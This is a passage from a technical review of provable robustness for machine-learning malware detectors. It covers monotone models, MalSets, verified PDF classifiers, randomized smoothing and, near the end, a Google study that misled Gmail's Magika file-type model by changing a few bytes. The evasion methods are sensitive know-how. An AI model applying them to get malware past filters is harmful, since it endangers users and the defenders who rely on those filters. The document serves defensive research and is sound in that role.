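Ordinary detectors lack this property because they treat benign features as evidence that a file is harmless. Take a toy detector that adds up the weights of a file's features and flags any file that scores 2 or more. One malicious feature is worth +4, and each benign feature is worth −0.5. If a file starts with only the malicious feature, its score is:

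score = 4 − 0.5 × (number of benign features added)

After four additions the score is 2 and the detector still flags the file. A fifth lowers the score to 1.5 and the file passes, although the malicious feature is still there. Adding good words got spam past Lowd and Meek's filters in the same way. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that a typical neural malware detector has this weakness too, because its first layer also adds up numbers for the features present, where benign features can cancel malicious ones.

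### A proof in two lines

A detector is monotone if raising a feature never lowers its score. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, define this for two lists of features, x and x′:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Suppose the detector flags a file with features x because its score f(x) is at least the threshold t. An attacker then adds content, which changes the features to x′.

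1. Adding content lowers no feature, so x ≤ x′.
2. The detector is monotone, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ t, and it flags the new file too.

The proof holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. But it doesn't require the detector to be accurate, since a detector that flags nothing or everything is also monotone. Monotonicity prevents additions from undoing a detection, but it doesn't help the detector catch malware it missed from the start.

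A developer can make the toy detector monotone by setting its negative weights to zero. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies a similar restriction to neural networks for malware and spam. For decision trees, Incer and colleagues used existing software that prevents a higher feature value from lowering the score.

The restriction limits what a detector can learn. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, notes that with yes/no features such a network can learn only monotone Boolean functions, which are rules built from "and" and "or" but never "not". It can't, for example, learn to flag programs that change system settings but have no uninstaller. He therefore also tried looser restrictions to recover accuracy.

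The toy detector shows why the monotone version loses accuracy. Suppose a harmless installer has the malicious feature and ten benign ones. The ordinary version gives it a score of −1 and lets it through, while the monotone version gives it 4 and raises a false alarm. To avoid such alarms, the developer has to lower the malicious feature's weight or raise the threshold, and either change lets some malware through.

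### The features have to be monotone too

The proof first assumes that adding content never lowers the model's inputs, which is often false in practice. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes the proportions in which different bytes occur in a program's readable text. If 100 of 1,000 bytes in that text have a suspicious value, adding 1,000 bytes with other values cuts the proportion from 10% to 5%. A monotone model can't prevent evasion if adding content lowers its inputs.

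Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested a monotone neural network on EMBER features. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. At least one attack evaded the monotone network for 28.5% of the programs, compared with 18% for an ordinary network that used the same features.

Researchers made a similar mistake with MalConv, the network that reads a program's raw bytes. They restricted its weights to non-negative values and expected that attackers could not evade it by appending content, but later studies did. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the failure to MalConv's embedding layer, which converts each byte into a list of numbers. Non-negative weights do not make that layer monotone, so the proof did not cover the whole detector.

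### Finding features that fit

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse. If no change in a stated set lets an attacker evade a detector, its developer can rewrite the detector as a step that converts the features, followed by a monotone model. For example, the developer can create a single feature that is 1 if the original detector flags the file and 0 if it doesn't. No permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, because the original detector is robust, and a model that returns this feature is monotone.

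The paper's proof uses the detector's score instead of its decision, which requires slightly more than robustness. With a threshold of 2, a detector can be robust even if some change lowers a score from 10 to 3, because 3 is still above the threshold. The proof works if it uses the decision instead.

In principle, a monotone detector can be as accurate as any other robust detector if it uses the right features. But the theorem derives those features from an existing robust detector, so it doesn't help a developer who doesn't have one.

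Gimenez and colleagues' method, ERDALT, tries to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. For each example, it computes how the attack changed the program's features:

δ = features of the changed program − features of the original

Suppose an attacker replaces a call to one file-opening function with a call to an equivalent function. The count for the first function falls by 1 and the count for the second rises by 1. Neither count is monotone under this change, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT therefore has a linear layer, L, that can form such sums and passes the results to a monotone network. Training penalises both classification errors and negative values of L(δ). If an attacker makes n changes and none of them produces a negative value, then:

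L(changed program) − L(original) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

The monotone network's inputs have not fallen, so its score can't fall either. This guarantee holds only if training covers every possible change δ and each kind of change affects the features of every program in the same way. Proportions break the second condition, because adding 1,000 bytes may halve a proportion in a short program and barely change it in a long one. ERDALT learns from a sample of attacks, so its developers call it empirically robust, not certified.

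The table shows some of their results.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 18% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 28.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 4% |
| Ordinary random forest | EMBER, without features that the example attacks lowered | 95.2% | 0% |
| Ordinary random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 1.5% |
| Monotone neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 0% |

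ERDALT clearly improved on the ordinary network, but a random forest with adversarial training gave similar protection and a higher AUC. A random forest without the features that attacks had lowered also had a higher AUC than ERDALT, and no attack evaded it in this test. That forest has no proof of robustness, however, and a different attack might well succeed, because the attacks tested were short and apparently came from the same software package as the training examples.

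The monotone network with 40 hand-picked features has a proof that adding content never helps an attacker who lacks the malware's source code. Its AUC of 69% is too low for it to be useful on its own.

### The cost in detection

Incer and colleagues measured how much monotonicity reduces a detector's performance, using 1.1 million Windows programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They considered how easily an attacker could change each of 13 feature categories and dropped five, including network addresses and metadata.

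They converted some of the remaining features to make them monotone. A count of opened files became a series of yes/no features, such as "opened at least 32 files", which extra activity can switch on but not off. They also reversed the feature for a trusted company's digital signature, so that it is 1 when the signature is missing, because an attacker can strip a signature such as Microsoft's from a program but would struggle to get one for malware. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

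The researchers trained detectors at five dates and tested each on the next 40,000 scans. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Some of the gap comes from the dropped features, which the ordinary detector still used, and the experiment can't separate that loss from the effect of the monotone model.

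Incer and colleagues did not attack either detector, so the claimed benefit rests on the proof and on their judgement of which changes are hard for attackers. They concede that malware authors could probably find another way to do what an imported function does, but expect this to take more work.

They also built a combined detector that flags a program if either the monotone or the ordinary model does. In one test, the monotone model caught 56% of malware and the ordinary one 69%, and together they caught 73% at a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker who makes only the permitted changes can't evade detection for the 56% that the monotone model caught, but may be able to for the other 17%. The combination detects nearly as much as an ordinary detector when nobody is attacking, and most operators would probably prefer it to a monotone model alone.

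In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) wanted monotonicity for a different reason. Their work, mostly done at the antivirus company Kaspersky, concerns detectors that monitor a program while it runs. An ordinary model may switch between "malicious" and "benign" several times as new actions appear in the log, whereas a monotone model's score can only rise.

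On complete logs, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.999998 and the best monotone model 0.993811. Given pairs of one benign and one malicious program, the monotone model therefore ranked the benign program higher in about 6 pairs per 1,000, compared with 2 per million for the ordinary model. When each program's score was instead its highest at any point in the log, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.51, little better than guessing, while the monotone model's stayed the same. The ordinary model was trained only on complete logs, so a version designed for partial logs might do better.

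### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues argue that earlier monotone detectors lost so much accuracy partly because they used a fixed list of features. Android detectors often use text strings that name things such as an app's permissions and the functions it calls. A typical detector keeps the 10,000 most useful strings from its training data and ignores the rest. In Herzog and colleagues' data, such a list covered only about 28% of a typical app's strings, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

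Their detector, MalSets, uses every string:

1. A general-purpose text encoder converts each string, including new ones, into 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network reduces these to 200 numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value found among the app's strings. This step is called max pooling.
4. The final layer, called the head, multiplies each of these values by a non-negative weight and adds them up.

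In symbols:

rⱼ = largest value at position j among the app's strings

score = b + w₁r₁ + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

An added string either leaves rⱼ alone or replaces it with something larger. No rⱼ can fall, so the score can't fall either.

Max pooling isn't enough without the restriction on the weights. Suppose there are only two positions, with values 3 and 2, and an added string raises the second value to 5. If b is 0, the score falls from 1 to −2 with weights of 1 and −1, but rises from 3.4 to 4 with weights of 1 and 0.2.

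Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets and twelve published detectors on Android apps from 2021, then updated each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. The apps come from the same dataset of 224,965 apps that McFadden and colleagues used.

Five attackers could each insert up to 100 code fragments from benign apps into a piece of malware. The weakest picked fragments at random and knew nothing about the detector's features. The strongest had full knowledge of each model and used APG, the greedy attack from the REPLICANT study, which the researchers adapted to MalSets. The table covers these two attackers and some of the detectors.

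| Detector | Hardening | F1 without attack | Evasion rate, random fragments | Evasion rate, APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets with unrestricted head | None | 48.1 | 46.9% | 96.5% |
| DRMD, a neural network | None | 43.6 | 49.2% | 100% |
| MalSets | Monotone | 38.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | None | 38.3 | 78.7% | 100% |
| RAMDA, a neural network | Other | 36.3 | 12.2% | 64.4% |
| SecSVM | Other | 26.9 | 68.5% | 100% |
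| Boosted decision trees | Monotone | 23.9 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin, a neural network | Monotone | 13.1 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof and would be the same even if the attackers could insert a million fragments. Running the attacks mainly checks that the software matches the design. The F1 scores, by contrast, are measurements on one dataset and could be quite different on another.

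MalSets lost 9.7 points of F1, or about a fifth, when made monotone. Boosted trees lost 37% of their F1, and DeepDrebin lost 65%. MalSets had a higher F1 than ten of the twelve published detectors, but DRMD and one other did better, so the paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance is somewhat overstated. All the scores are low. Herzog and colleagues also compare F1 instead of detection at a fixed false positive rate, so an operator with a strict limit on false alarms can't tell how much detection they would lose by switching to a monotone model.

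Whether MalSets is the better choice depends on how much malware attackers disguise. When APG attacked every malicious app that the unrestricted version had detected, that version's F1 fell from 48.1 to 2.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. A rough calculation from these averages, assuming false alarms stay constant, suggests that MalSets does better once attackers disguise more than about a quarter of the malware. If attackers could only insert random fragments, that threshold would rise to about half.

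Retraining on some of the disguised apps narrows the gap. In another test, the apps that analysts labelled each month for retraining could include disguised ones. APG then evaded the unrestricted version only 24.5% of the time, and that version's F1 was 36.7, close to MalSets' 38.4. But an attacker can try to keep analysts from selecting the disguised apps by adding fragments until the detector is confident that each app is benign. When APG did this, the unrestricted version's F1 fell to 30.3. DRMD did best among the detectors without a guarantee, with an F1 of 34.1.

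### What the guarantee leaves out

An attacker can still lower MalSets' score by removing or hiding a malicious string. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible, but exclude both from their tests. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants general protection against evasion. Xu and colleagues' search, for example, deleted and replaced objects as well as inserting them. Researchers have proved robustness to some changes other than additions, but usually only when the changes are limited in size.

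The guarantee also requires the feature extractor, the program that produces the list of strings, to keep listing every original string after the attacker adds content. If an extractor stops reading at a size limit, added content could push malicious strings past it, and the score could fall even though the model is monotone. The attacks in Herzog and colleagues' study used precomputed lists of the strings each fragment adds, so they did not test the extractor on modified apps.

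A monotone detector also can't recognise malware by what it lacks. Suppose a malicious app's only notable feature is permission to send text messages. A legitimate messaging app has the same permission, along with a contact list and a settings screen. Because the messaging app has every feature of the malicious one, a monotone detector must give it at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the messaging app.

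Herzog and colleagues estimate that 32% of malware has this problem when the detector uses 10,000 strings. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 strings and to 3% with all of them, because a longer list is more likely to include a string that the benign app lacks. This helps explain why MalSets loses less accuracy than monotone detectors with a fixed list. Even so, a monotone detector may have to miss much more than 3% of malware, because a difference in one obscure string may not be enough to learn from.

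### Commercial use

Microsoft began using monotone models in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, after Incer and colleagues published their proposal. In 2019 it reported running three of them in the cloud. They detected less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft ran them alongside those models and combined the results. According to the company, one of the three protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

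That number is evidence that the model contributed something, but it doesn't measure how much of the malware was deliberately evasive. Microsoft gave no false positive rate either. Its main example was malware signed with trusted certificates, which some attackers obtained by impersonating real businesses. An ordinary model may treat such a signature as evidence that the file is benign, while Microsoft's monotone models ignore it. Incer and colleagues' detector does use signatures, but only from well-known companies that had never signed malware in the researchers' data, so its guarantee depends on attackers not obtaining such a signature.

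Whether Microsoft's product has the guarantee also depends on how it combines its models. Incer and colleagues' combined detector keeps the guarantee for everything the monotone model flags, because that model can trigger an alarm by itself. Microsoft uses a stacked ensemble, in which another model makes the final decision from the other models' scores. If added content lowers the ordinary models' scores, the final decision could change to benign even though the monotone score has not fallen. The whole product would have the guarantee only if the final model were monotone too, or if a high monotone score were enough to block a file.

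Microsoft's more recent documentation for Defender Antivirus still describes machine-learning models on the user's device and further analysis in the cloud, but the description is too general to show whether the monotone models are still in use. The figure of 200,000 devices is about seven years old.

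## How much of a detector's robustness can be proved?

The monotonicity proof covers only added content. Most proofs that also cover deletions and replacements apply to one detector, one malicious file and a specified set of changes to that file.

An analysis may find an evasive sample in the set, prove that the set contains none, or do neither. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete. If a file gets a certificate, no permitted variation changes the detector's decision, but a file may fail to get one even though no permitted variation would evade detection. So neither a failed proof nor a failed attack settles whether evasion is possible.

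### Why a proof can fail for a robust detector

Many neural networks are built from a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above 0, and an attacker can set a feature x to any value between 0 and 1. The score is:

score = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The two ReLU terms cancel, so the score is always 0.5 and the attacker can't evade the detector. A common way to prove such things is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with the range of values it can take. Here each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation gives:

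lowest score = 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5

highest score = 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5

The range extends below 0, so the proof fails. Interval arithmetic includes the case where one term is 0 and the other is 1, which can't happen because both depend on the same x.

Symbolic interval analysis avoids some of these errors by carrying formulas in x through the calculation instead of ranges. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the score is 0.5 + x − x = 0.5 and the proof succeeds. If x can range from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at 0, and the method has to enclose it between two straight lines, 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The computed score then ranges from 0 to 1. This range is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but it includes 0, so it still doesn't prove that the score stays above 0.

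### Estimated and verified accuracy

Because of these inconclusive cases, measuring robustness requires two percentages, which Chen, Wang and colleagues define in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. Estimated robust accuracy is the share of test files that the detector still classifies correctly under known attacks. Verified robust accuracy is the share that it provably classifies correctly under every permitted variation.

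Suppose a tester has 1,000 malicious files, proves that 850 can't evade detection, finds evasive versions of 50, and can't settle the other 100. Verified accuracy is 85% and estimated accuracy is 95%. Every file with a proof is truly robust, and every truly robust file survives all attacks, so:

verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ estimated accuracy

The best possible attack would therefore have an evasion rate between 5% and 15%. A better attack would lower the estimated accuracy, and a better proof method would raise the verified accuracy. The true accuracy lies between the two only if both are calculated for the same files and the same permitted changes. An attack that makes other changes can easily push estimated accuracy below verified accuracy.

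### Searches whose failure is a proof

The two percentages are equal if a search always finds an evasive sample when one exists, because a failed search then proves that none exists. For small sets, such as the 499,500 pairs of words in the earlier spam example, the search can try every variation. For larger sets, it has to rule out many variations at once.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, built such a search for models made of many decision trees, like PDFrate's. They translate the model into a mixed integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns record the answer to each test in the trees and the leaf, or end point, that each tree reaches. The constraints require that:

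- the answers are consistent (a feature below 3 is also below 5);
- each tree reaches exactly one leaf, the one its answers lead to;
- the scores at those leaves add up to the opposite label.

A solver then looks for the solution that changes the original input least. It divides the problem into cases and discards any that can't improve on the best solution so far. If it finishes and the best solution changes seven features, it has proved that no combination of six or fewer changes will evade the detector.

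Such a search can take a very long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a tree ensemble gives at least one input a positive score is NP-complete, so finding the smallest evasion is NP-hard. No known method solves all large problems of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns 3-SAT, a hard problem, into a question about trees. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". For a list of 13 clauses, Kantchelian and colleagues build 13 trees, one per clause. Each tree returns 1 if its clause is satisfied and −13 if it isn't. The total is 13 if all the clauses are satisfied, and −1 or less if any clause fails. Anyone who could quickly find an input with a positive total could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

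This result concerns the worst case, and many real models are easier. In tests on images of handwritten digits, the solver found the smallest evasions of ordinary tree ensembles in acceptable time. The solver was still running after a day on a version that Kantchelian and colleagues had hardened with more than 11 million evasive images, so for that model they reported the best evasions found within an hour.

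The searches against the hardened model didn't finish, so there may be smaller evasions than the ones they found. The smallest ones found changed more pixels than the smallest for the ordinary model, but this doesn't prove that hardening helped. By three other measures of the size of a change, the evasions found were smaller than the ordinary model's true minimum. Hardening must have made the model easier to evade by those measures, since a longer search could only have found even smaller changes.

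### Proofs about the structure of PDFs

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network so that symbolic interval analysis could prove it robust for most PDF malware. Like Hidost, the network checks which structural paths a file contains. It looks for 3,514 paths, which belong to 42 subtrees directly under the document's root, such as its pages and metadata.

The attacker model limits how many subtrees an attacker can change, but not the changes inside each one. The pages subtree alone has 1,195 features, which gives 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations.

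To check insertions into one subtree, the analysis lets every missing feature in that subtree take any value from 0 to 1 and computes a range for the network's output. The proof succeeds if every output in that range gives the malicious label. The analysis repeats this for each of the 42 subtrees and 3,416 malicious test files, for a total of 143,472 checks. For deletions, it varies the features that are present instead.

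Training then minimises the sum of two quantities:

error on the original file + an upper bound on the error over all permitted variations

Adversarial training uses the worst error that an attack found, which may be lower than the true worst error. Training on the upper bound avoids this underestimate, but the bound may be too high, and training against errors that can't occur can make the network less accurate.

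The table shows verified accuracy on malicious files for some of the detectors. "One-subtree training" means Chen and colleagues trained the network to resist insertions into or deletions from any one subtree.

| Detector | False positive rate | Deletions, one subtree | Deletions, two subtrees | Insertions, one subtree | Insertions, all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
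| Adversarial training | 0.15% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Verified, one-subtree training | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Verified, with insertions everywhere added | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

Chen and colleagues' main result is an average verified accuracy of 92.27% for the network with one-subtree training, a large gain over the ordinary network's average of about 47%. Each average combines separate results for deletions from one subtree, deletions from two, and insertions into one. The share of files with all three guarantees is lower and must be between 77% and 85%. None of the proofs covers an attacker who deletes from one subtree and inserts into another.

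The hardened network's false positive rate is 0.56%, eight times the ordinary network's 0.07%, though that is only about 15 of the 2,698 benign test files. Training against larger sets of changes raises the rate further, because a malicious file with a lot of added benign content starts to look like a benign file.

Some zeros in the table are the network's true accuracy under attack, while others are only lower bounds. For the network with one-subtree training, an attack that inserted content throughout the file evaded detection every time in feature space, so its true accuracy against insertions into all 42 subtrees is 0%. For the adversarially trained network, verified accuracy against insertions into one subtree was 0%, but 84.6% of files survived the attack, so the true value could be almost anything between 0% and 84.6%.

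Tests on that network also showed that the attack searched less effectively when it had more options. When it could insert into all 42 subtrees, 94.7% of files survived, compared with 84.6% when it could use only one. Every evasive sample possible with one subtree is also possible with all 42, so the true figure for all 42 can't be higher than 84.6%.

### Attackers who go beyond the permitted changes

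Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who could insert and delete anywhere. In the white-box test, a gradient attack changed the features directly for up to 200,000 steps. The network with one-subtree training still classified 7.38% of files correctly, compared with 0.32% for the adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues report this as a 7% gain, meaning percentage points. The evasion rate was 92.6%, compared with 99.7% for the adversarially trained network.

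Even this small gain may not carry over to real malware. When the researchers turned the evasive features back into PDFs, the attack failed on an average of about 94% of files across the detectors, largely because it had broken the malware.

They then ran an improved version of Xu and colleagues' search on real PDFs. It evaded both the ordinary network and the one hardened with one-subtree training on every seed, but the hardened network took more work to evade. The search had evaded the ordinary network on every seed by the time it had changed 133 features, but it had to change up to 475 to do the same with the hardened one. It also needed up to 21 times as many changes to the files themselves.

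The network trained on insertions everywhere did better than the monotone trees. The comparison is reasonably fair because their false positive rates were similar, at 1.89% for the network and 1.78% for the trees. Chen and colleagues designed an attack for each. The attack on the monotone trees moved the exploit to a different trigger in the file and deleted other content. It evaded detection on every seed with at most ten changed features. The attack on the network also spread its changes over many subtrees, and its evasion rate was 56% after three weeks. The search had stalled by then, so a better one would probably evade detection more often. Proofs that covered both insertions and deletions were associated with much better protection than a proof about insertions alone.

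### Properties that hold for every input

Verified accuracy describes the test files. New malware may differ from them, and an attacker can pick a seed for which there is no proof. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore trained detectors to have global properties, which hold for every possible input. Monotonicity is one example. Another, which they call high confidence, concerns features that cost an attacker almost nothing to change:

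if the detector gives an input at least a 98% probability of being malicious, changing any one low-cost feature can't make it benign

To decide which features are low-cost, they looked at 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. They therefore treated a short name as expensive to obtain and the length of a longer name as a low-cost feature.

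Their detectors add up the scores of simple rules. In one that looks for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, a rule might lower the score by 1.99 if a page doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and runs at most one background task. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Write an integer program that describes a pair of inputs that would violate the property.
2. Ask a solver for such a pair.
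3. If the solver finds one, add a constraint that rules it out, retrain the detector and return to step 1.
4. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, the property is proved.

Training fails if the constraints contradict each other, but this didn't happen in the experiments. The verifier works for rules and trees. For neural networks, the researchers instead used an attack to search for violations of the property. They recorded the property as refuted if the attack found a violation, and as unknown otherwise.

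A detector with all five properties caught 81.6% of Twitter spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for an ordinary one, and its false positive rate was 2.4% instead of 2.3%. The detector for mining websites still caught every malicious site in the test, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Some operators would accept the Twitter detector's lower accuracy, but the mining detector's extra false positives would be hard to justify in a filter that checks ordinary web traffic.

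A global property applies to every input, but only to the changes it specifies. The high-confidence property gives no guarantee about a spam account with a 97% score, or one whose owner changes two low-cost features at once. A detector can also satisfy the property trivially, as one ordinary monotone model did because it never used the low-cost feature.

### Voting over damaged copies of a file

Randomized smoothing needs only the model's decisions, whereas the methods above need access to its internals and become harder to apply as models grow. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and returns the most common answer. A small change to the file can alter only some of these classifications, so a large enough majority guarantees that such a change won't alter the final answer.

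Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, applied this to MalConv, the neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They alter each copy by deleting most of its bytes at random:

1. Make many copies of the file, deleting each byte with probability p, for example 99.5%.
2. Let MalConv, retrained on such copies, label each one, and take the majority label.
3. Make a fresh batch of copies and use their votes to compute μ, a cautious lower estimate of the chance that a random copy gets the majority label.
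4. Compute the radius, the number of byte edits that provably can't change the majority.

Suppose the majority label is "malicious" and the attacker replaces r bytes. A random copy loses all r of them with probability pʳ, and is then exactly like a copy of the original file with the same bytes missing. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − pʳ, can vote differently:

share of malicious votes after r edits ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

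The label holds as long as this stays at or above one half, so the radius is:

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because μ is estimated from a sample.

With p at 99.5%, the radius can't exceed 138 bytes even if every copy gets the same label. The median radius in the tests was 137 bytes, so most files were near the limit. If a simple majority decides the label, the only way to raise the limit is to delete more of each copy, which leaves MalConv fewer bytes to classify.

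| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy without attack | Median radius | Share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.03% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.23% |

At 99.5% deletion, the detector was both correct and certified against 128 edits for 91% of test files. On a second collection of Windows programs, accuracy fell further, from 98.9% to 86.9%, for a median certified radius of 68 bytes.

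Huang and colleagues could also raise the median radius for malicious files to 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy, by flagging a file on far fewer than half the votes. By the formula, about 5% of the votes would be enough to flag a file. This weakens the guarantees for benign files, but attackers rarely want their targets' benign files flagged.

A radius of 128 bytes covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ variations of a 10-kilobyte file, but the guarantee is narrower than that number suggests. Some small edits do matter. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches from a widely used set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But when they ran six published attacks with no limit on edits, four went far beyond the certified radius. Smoothing still gave the lowest evasion rate against four of the six, and cut the rate by 20 percentage points for one attack that had no known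 defence. These results are useful, but they come from testing, and the certificates don't explain or guarantee them.

Newer certificates of this kind adjust the deletion rate to the length of the input. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaptDel* that this increased the median number of variations covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about six million ways to replace one word, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only roughly five more edits. The tests used text, and the gain could be different for malware because program files vary so much in length.

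Smoothing is also slow, since each file needs a thousand or more runs of the model. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only one run for the certificate, plus some for the vote. On a standard set of images, it certified 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for full smoothing with 2,000 runs. However, the substitute has no guarantee for each input, only that it will wrongly approve at most 5% of inputs on average. This guarantee holds only if the original inputs resemble those used to calibrate the method. That condition is more likely to hold for ordinary images than for malware, because attackers choose which files to start from and can reuse any file that gets through.

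### A certificate that doesn't fit its noise

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply smoothing to 2,381 features of Windows programs instead of to the bytes. They make 50 altered copies of a program's features by setting some groups of features to zero and adding random noise to a few of the rest. The copies vote, and the radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

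Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance on the bell curve. In their example, 90 of 100 copies agree, p is 0.78, σ is 0.3 and the radius is about 0.23. The radius is a distance between two lists of features, so its meaning depends on the features' units. If the model uses plain counts, one extra text string in a program changes a count by 1, which is more than the radius.

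A more serious problem is that this formula applies to smoothing that adds noise of equal strength to every feature. In the training procedure that Giri and colleagues describe, each copy keeps 80% of the groups and adds noise to 10% of the features in them, so about 72% of copies contain any given feature unchanged. Suppose the underlying model flags a program only if one feature is at least 1. Lowering that feature from 1 to 0.999 would flip the votes of all those copies, but the formula can give a radius many times larger than 0.001. The radii are therefore not valid guarantees for the method as described.

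The experiments also provide little evidence about evasion. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a program that changes its code but preserves its behaviour. They conclude that rewriting significantly degrades ordinary detectors, but their ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A large gap appeared only after they also added random noise to the features. With 40% of the feature groups affected, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and adding random noise doesn't test it against an attacker who looks for a weakness.

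### Malicious programs outside the certified sets

A malware author can change more than 128 bytes or one subtree of an earlier file. The author can rewrite the program from scratch so that it shares almost no bytes with the old version and still steals the same passwords.

Developers can't certify a detector against all programs that behave maliciously. There are infinitely many, so no detector can list them. It also follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever carry out a given action. A usable certificate has to define the programs it covers by something a computer can check, such as bytes, paths or feature values, and that set never quite matches the set of malicious programs.

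An exact search for evasive features can find ones that produce harmless files. Chen and colleagues attacked the monotone trees with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search, which found evasive features for all 3,416 malicious PDFs with at most 15 changes each. None of the PDFs built from those features was still malicious, because the changes had deleted the exploits.

A proof can also leave out files that behave maliciously. Chen and colleagues' proofs covered variations of malicious files, but not of benign ones. They also tested 250 reverse-mimicry files, which hide malicious content in a benign PDF and still behaved maliciously in the sandbox. The network with an average verified accuracy of 92.27% missed all 250, and the one trained on insertions everywhere missed 49%.

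## Does hardening help in a deployed malware filter?

Most of the detectors discussed so far were research models. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a model from a commercial antivirus product but attacked it outside that product. Microsoft gave figures for the devices its monotone models protected, but not for attacks the models withstood. The best evidence from a running filter comes from Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) report getting a malicious file through Gmail's filter and designing a defence that Google then deployed. The researchers were all at Google or Google DeepMind, and Gmail's team approved the tests in advance.

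### How a misrouted file gets past the scanners

Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail scans in stages. A fast scanner first looks for signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If it finds none, other programs identify the file's type and send the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of these programs is Magika, Google's open-source neural network, which reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file and picks one of 113 types.

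Gmail adopted Magika because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools. Magika's developers had never claimed that it resisted attacks. Magika doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but an attacker who makes it mistake a malicious PDF for another file type can keep the file from reaching the PDF scanner, and so doesn't have to fool the scanner.

The public Magika model had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to choose which bytes to change. On 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes misled Magika 90% of the time, but some of the altered files would no longer have opened. They then changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments. Across seven common formats, they needed to change 13 bytes to mislead Magika 90% of the time, and with more changes they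 always succeeded.

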